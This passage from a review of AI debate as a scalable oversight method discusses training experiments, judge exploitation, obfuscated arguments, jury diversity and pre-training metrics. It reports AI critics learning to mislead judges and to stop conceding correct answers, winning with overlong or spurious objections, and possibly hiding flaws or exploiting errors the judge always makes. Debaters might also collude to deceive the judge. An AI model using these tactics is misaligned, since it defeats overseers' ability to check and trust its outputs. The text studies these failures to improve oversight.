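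The same pressure also discouraged honesty in the critic. The critic was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded with whatever share of the judge's votes the generator lost. Prompting it instead for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

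This asymmetry is partly deliberate. According to the research team's summary of the work, only the generator's first answer is used in deployment. Training can therefore still serve its purpose when the critic misleads the judge, if the pressure makes the generator's answers more accurate.

### When the critic wins too easily

Training fails if the critic exploits the judge too much. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

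In a similar 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems and judge the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments), whereas their own harder problems left room for both skills to improve.

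An agent can improve while its judge gets worse because the agent's incentive depends on a − b, the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers, not on the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose the judge initially approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 5% after the critic learns to exploit her. If 80% of the answers are right, her accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. The generator's incentive to be right is half as strong as before, but being right still raises its chance of approval by 25 percentage points.

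If the critic wins almost every debate, a and b both approach zero, and the reward for being right nearly disappears. This may partly explain why accuracy collapsed without word limits. Training one model in both roles could have made the problem worse, since the roles may interfere with each other, as Kenton and colleagues note.

Being able to recognise the truth isn't enough for the critic to persuade the judge, either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

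### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest agent might win by making its errors too hard to find, even with a fair judge and a well-balanced game. Barnes described this problem in 2020, after working with Christiano on debates between people, and called such cases obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an agent defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of them wrong. Its opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but not which step fails. If it challenges one step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. It could instead say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge can't tell the two situations apart, she has to give both conclusions the same probability. Then t equals f and the Agent Score Difference (ASD) is zero, so an agent scores the same for lying as for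 telling the truth.

A test run before training might not reveal this. Models that have only been prompted to argue have had no incentive to find such arguments, whereas training would reward an agent for finding them. Arnesen and colleagues say their own positive result doesn't rule out that stronger models will confuse judges this way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different form of debate in 2025 to reduce the problem. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability, and the prover must then dispute a probability it considers wrong. The estimator no longer has to find the hidden flaw itself. Their proof that an honest agent can win without far more computation than a dishonest one depends on a stability condition, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion.

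The proof concerns how well agents could play, but training may not produce agents that play that well. The theory requires agents to find nearly the best reply to each other, and the training signal to reflect the intended incentives faithfully. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language-model agents in prover–estimator debates on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but report that those assumptions broke down with models of limited capacity.

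### Errors that every judge makes

Judges' random mistakes are easier to correct than their consistent ones. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 87% of the time when they err independently, but only 70% of the time when they are all wrong on the same questions. The eight votes per solution that Kenton and colleagues averaged all come from one model, so averaging them reduces the model's random variation but not its consistent errors.

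Training makes the judge's consistent errors more important because the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose one kind of wrong answer makes up 1% of the agent's answers before training, and the judge always approves it. This adds at most one percentage point to the share of answers that are falsely approved, which a test could easily miss. An agent that learns to give that kind of answer every time would win every verdict.

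In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this risk in recursive debates, which break a question into smaller ones. As Carro and colleagues report, the three researchers showed that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the danger. They also stressed the worst claims an adversary could bring about, which an average over ordinary questions doesn't measure.

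Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When people voted after a debate and more confident votes counted for more, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Language-model juries gained much less. Panels of seven different models, each assigned a different persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the case after the debate, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the single-model panels, members in the minority abandoned correct views more often than mistaken ones. Adding more judges did not improve accuracy.

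These results fit the prediction that a jury will not correct errors its members share. But the debaters defended fixed statements and were not trained on the verdicts. No one has yet tested whether a diverse jury would stay accurate against agents trained to persuade it, or whether those agents would learn to exploit errors common to all its members.

In their summary, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training counteracts this. In their experiments, training a critic alongside the generator counteracted it, but in preliminary runs a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic. Even a critic that learns would provide no protection if it and the generator already shared a goal of misleading the judge, because they could cooperate instead of competing.

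### Has any score predicted the result of training?

No metric measured before training has yet been shown to predict how training will turn out. To show this, researchers would have to score several protocols, train agents under each, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by training outcome. The training experiments described here didn't do this with ASD, honest advantage in Elo points, or any other score.

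The 2024 debates in which Khan and colleagues selected the best of several drafts came closest to predicting the effects of training. Judges in those debates were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and Arnesen and colleagues later found the same trend on the same dataset when they trained debaters. The results for consultants matched less well. Selecting drafts had made judges less accurate, while training left their accuracy about the same, possibly because Arnesen and colleagues had first corrected their judge's tendency to agree.

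In mathematics, the 2024 tests of untrained agents found no clear link between debaters' skill and judge accuracy, but training with a critic in 2026 still helped. The tests aren't equivalent, because the later work used stronger models and let the generator choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate's main benefit emerges during training, which a test of untrained agents would miss.

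The pre-deployment audit by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to a usable forecast. It checks their two conditions, that the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's objections. But the audit tests agents at a single moment, without training them. A critic that concedes honestly during the audit may stop conceding once it is rewarded for winning, as the critic in the training experiment did.

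Their advice to save computing time by dropping rebuttals may not carry over to training either. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critic, kept MCC more stable and improved accuracy. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

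The same experiment casts doubt on using the judge's starting quality to predict the results of training. The weakened judge in three-turn debates had a lower MCC than the normal judge in two-turn debates, but its MCC declined at a similar rate, and the generators reached nearly the same accuracy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a low level slows learning. A single measurement before training gives the level but not the rate of decline.

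Repeating the measurement early in training would give some idea of how fast the score declines, using a fraction of the compute of a full run. Testing whether that early decline predicts the final result would require comparing more protocols under the same conditions than anyone has yet. With only three protocols, a random ranking would be correct one time in six.
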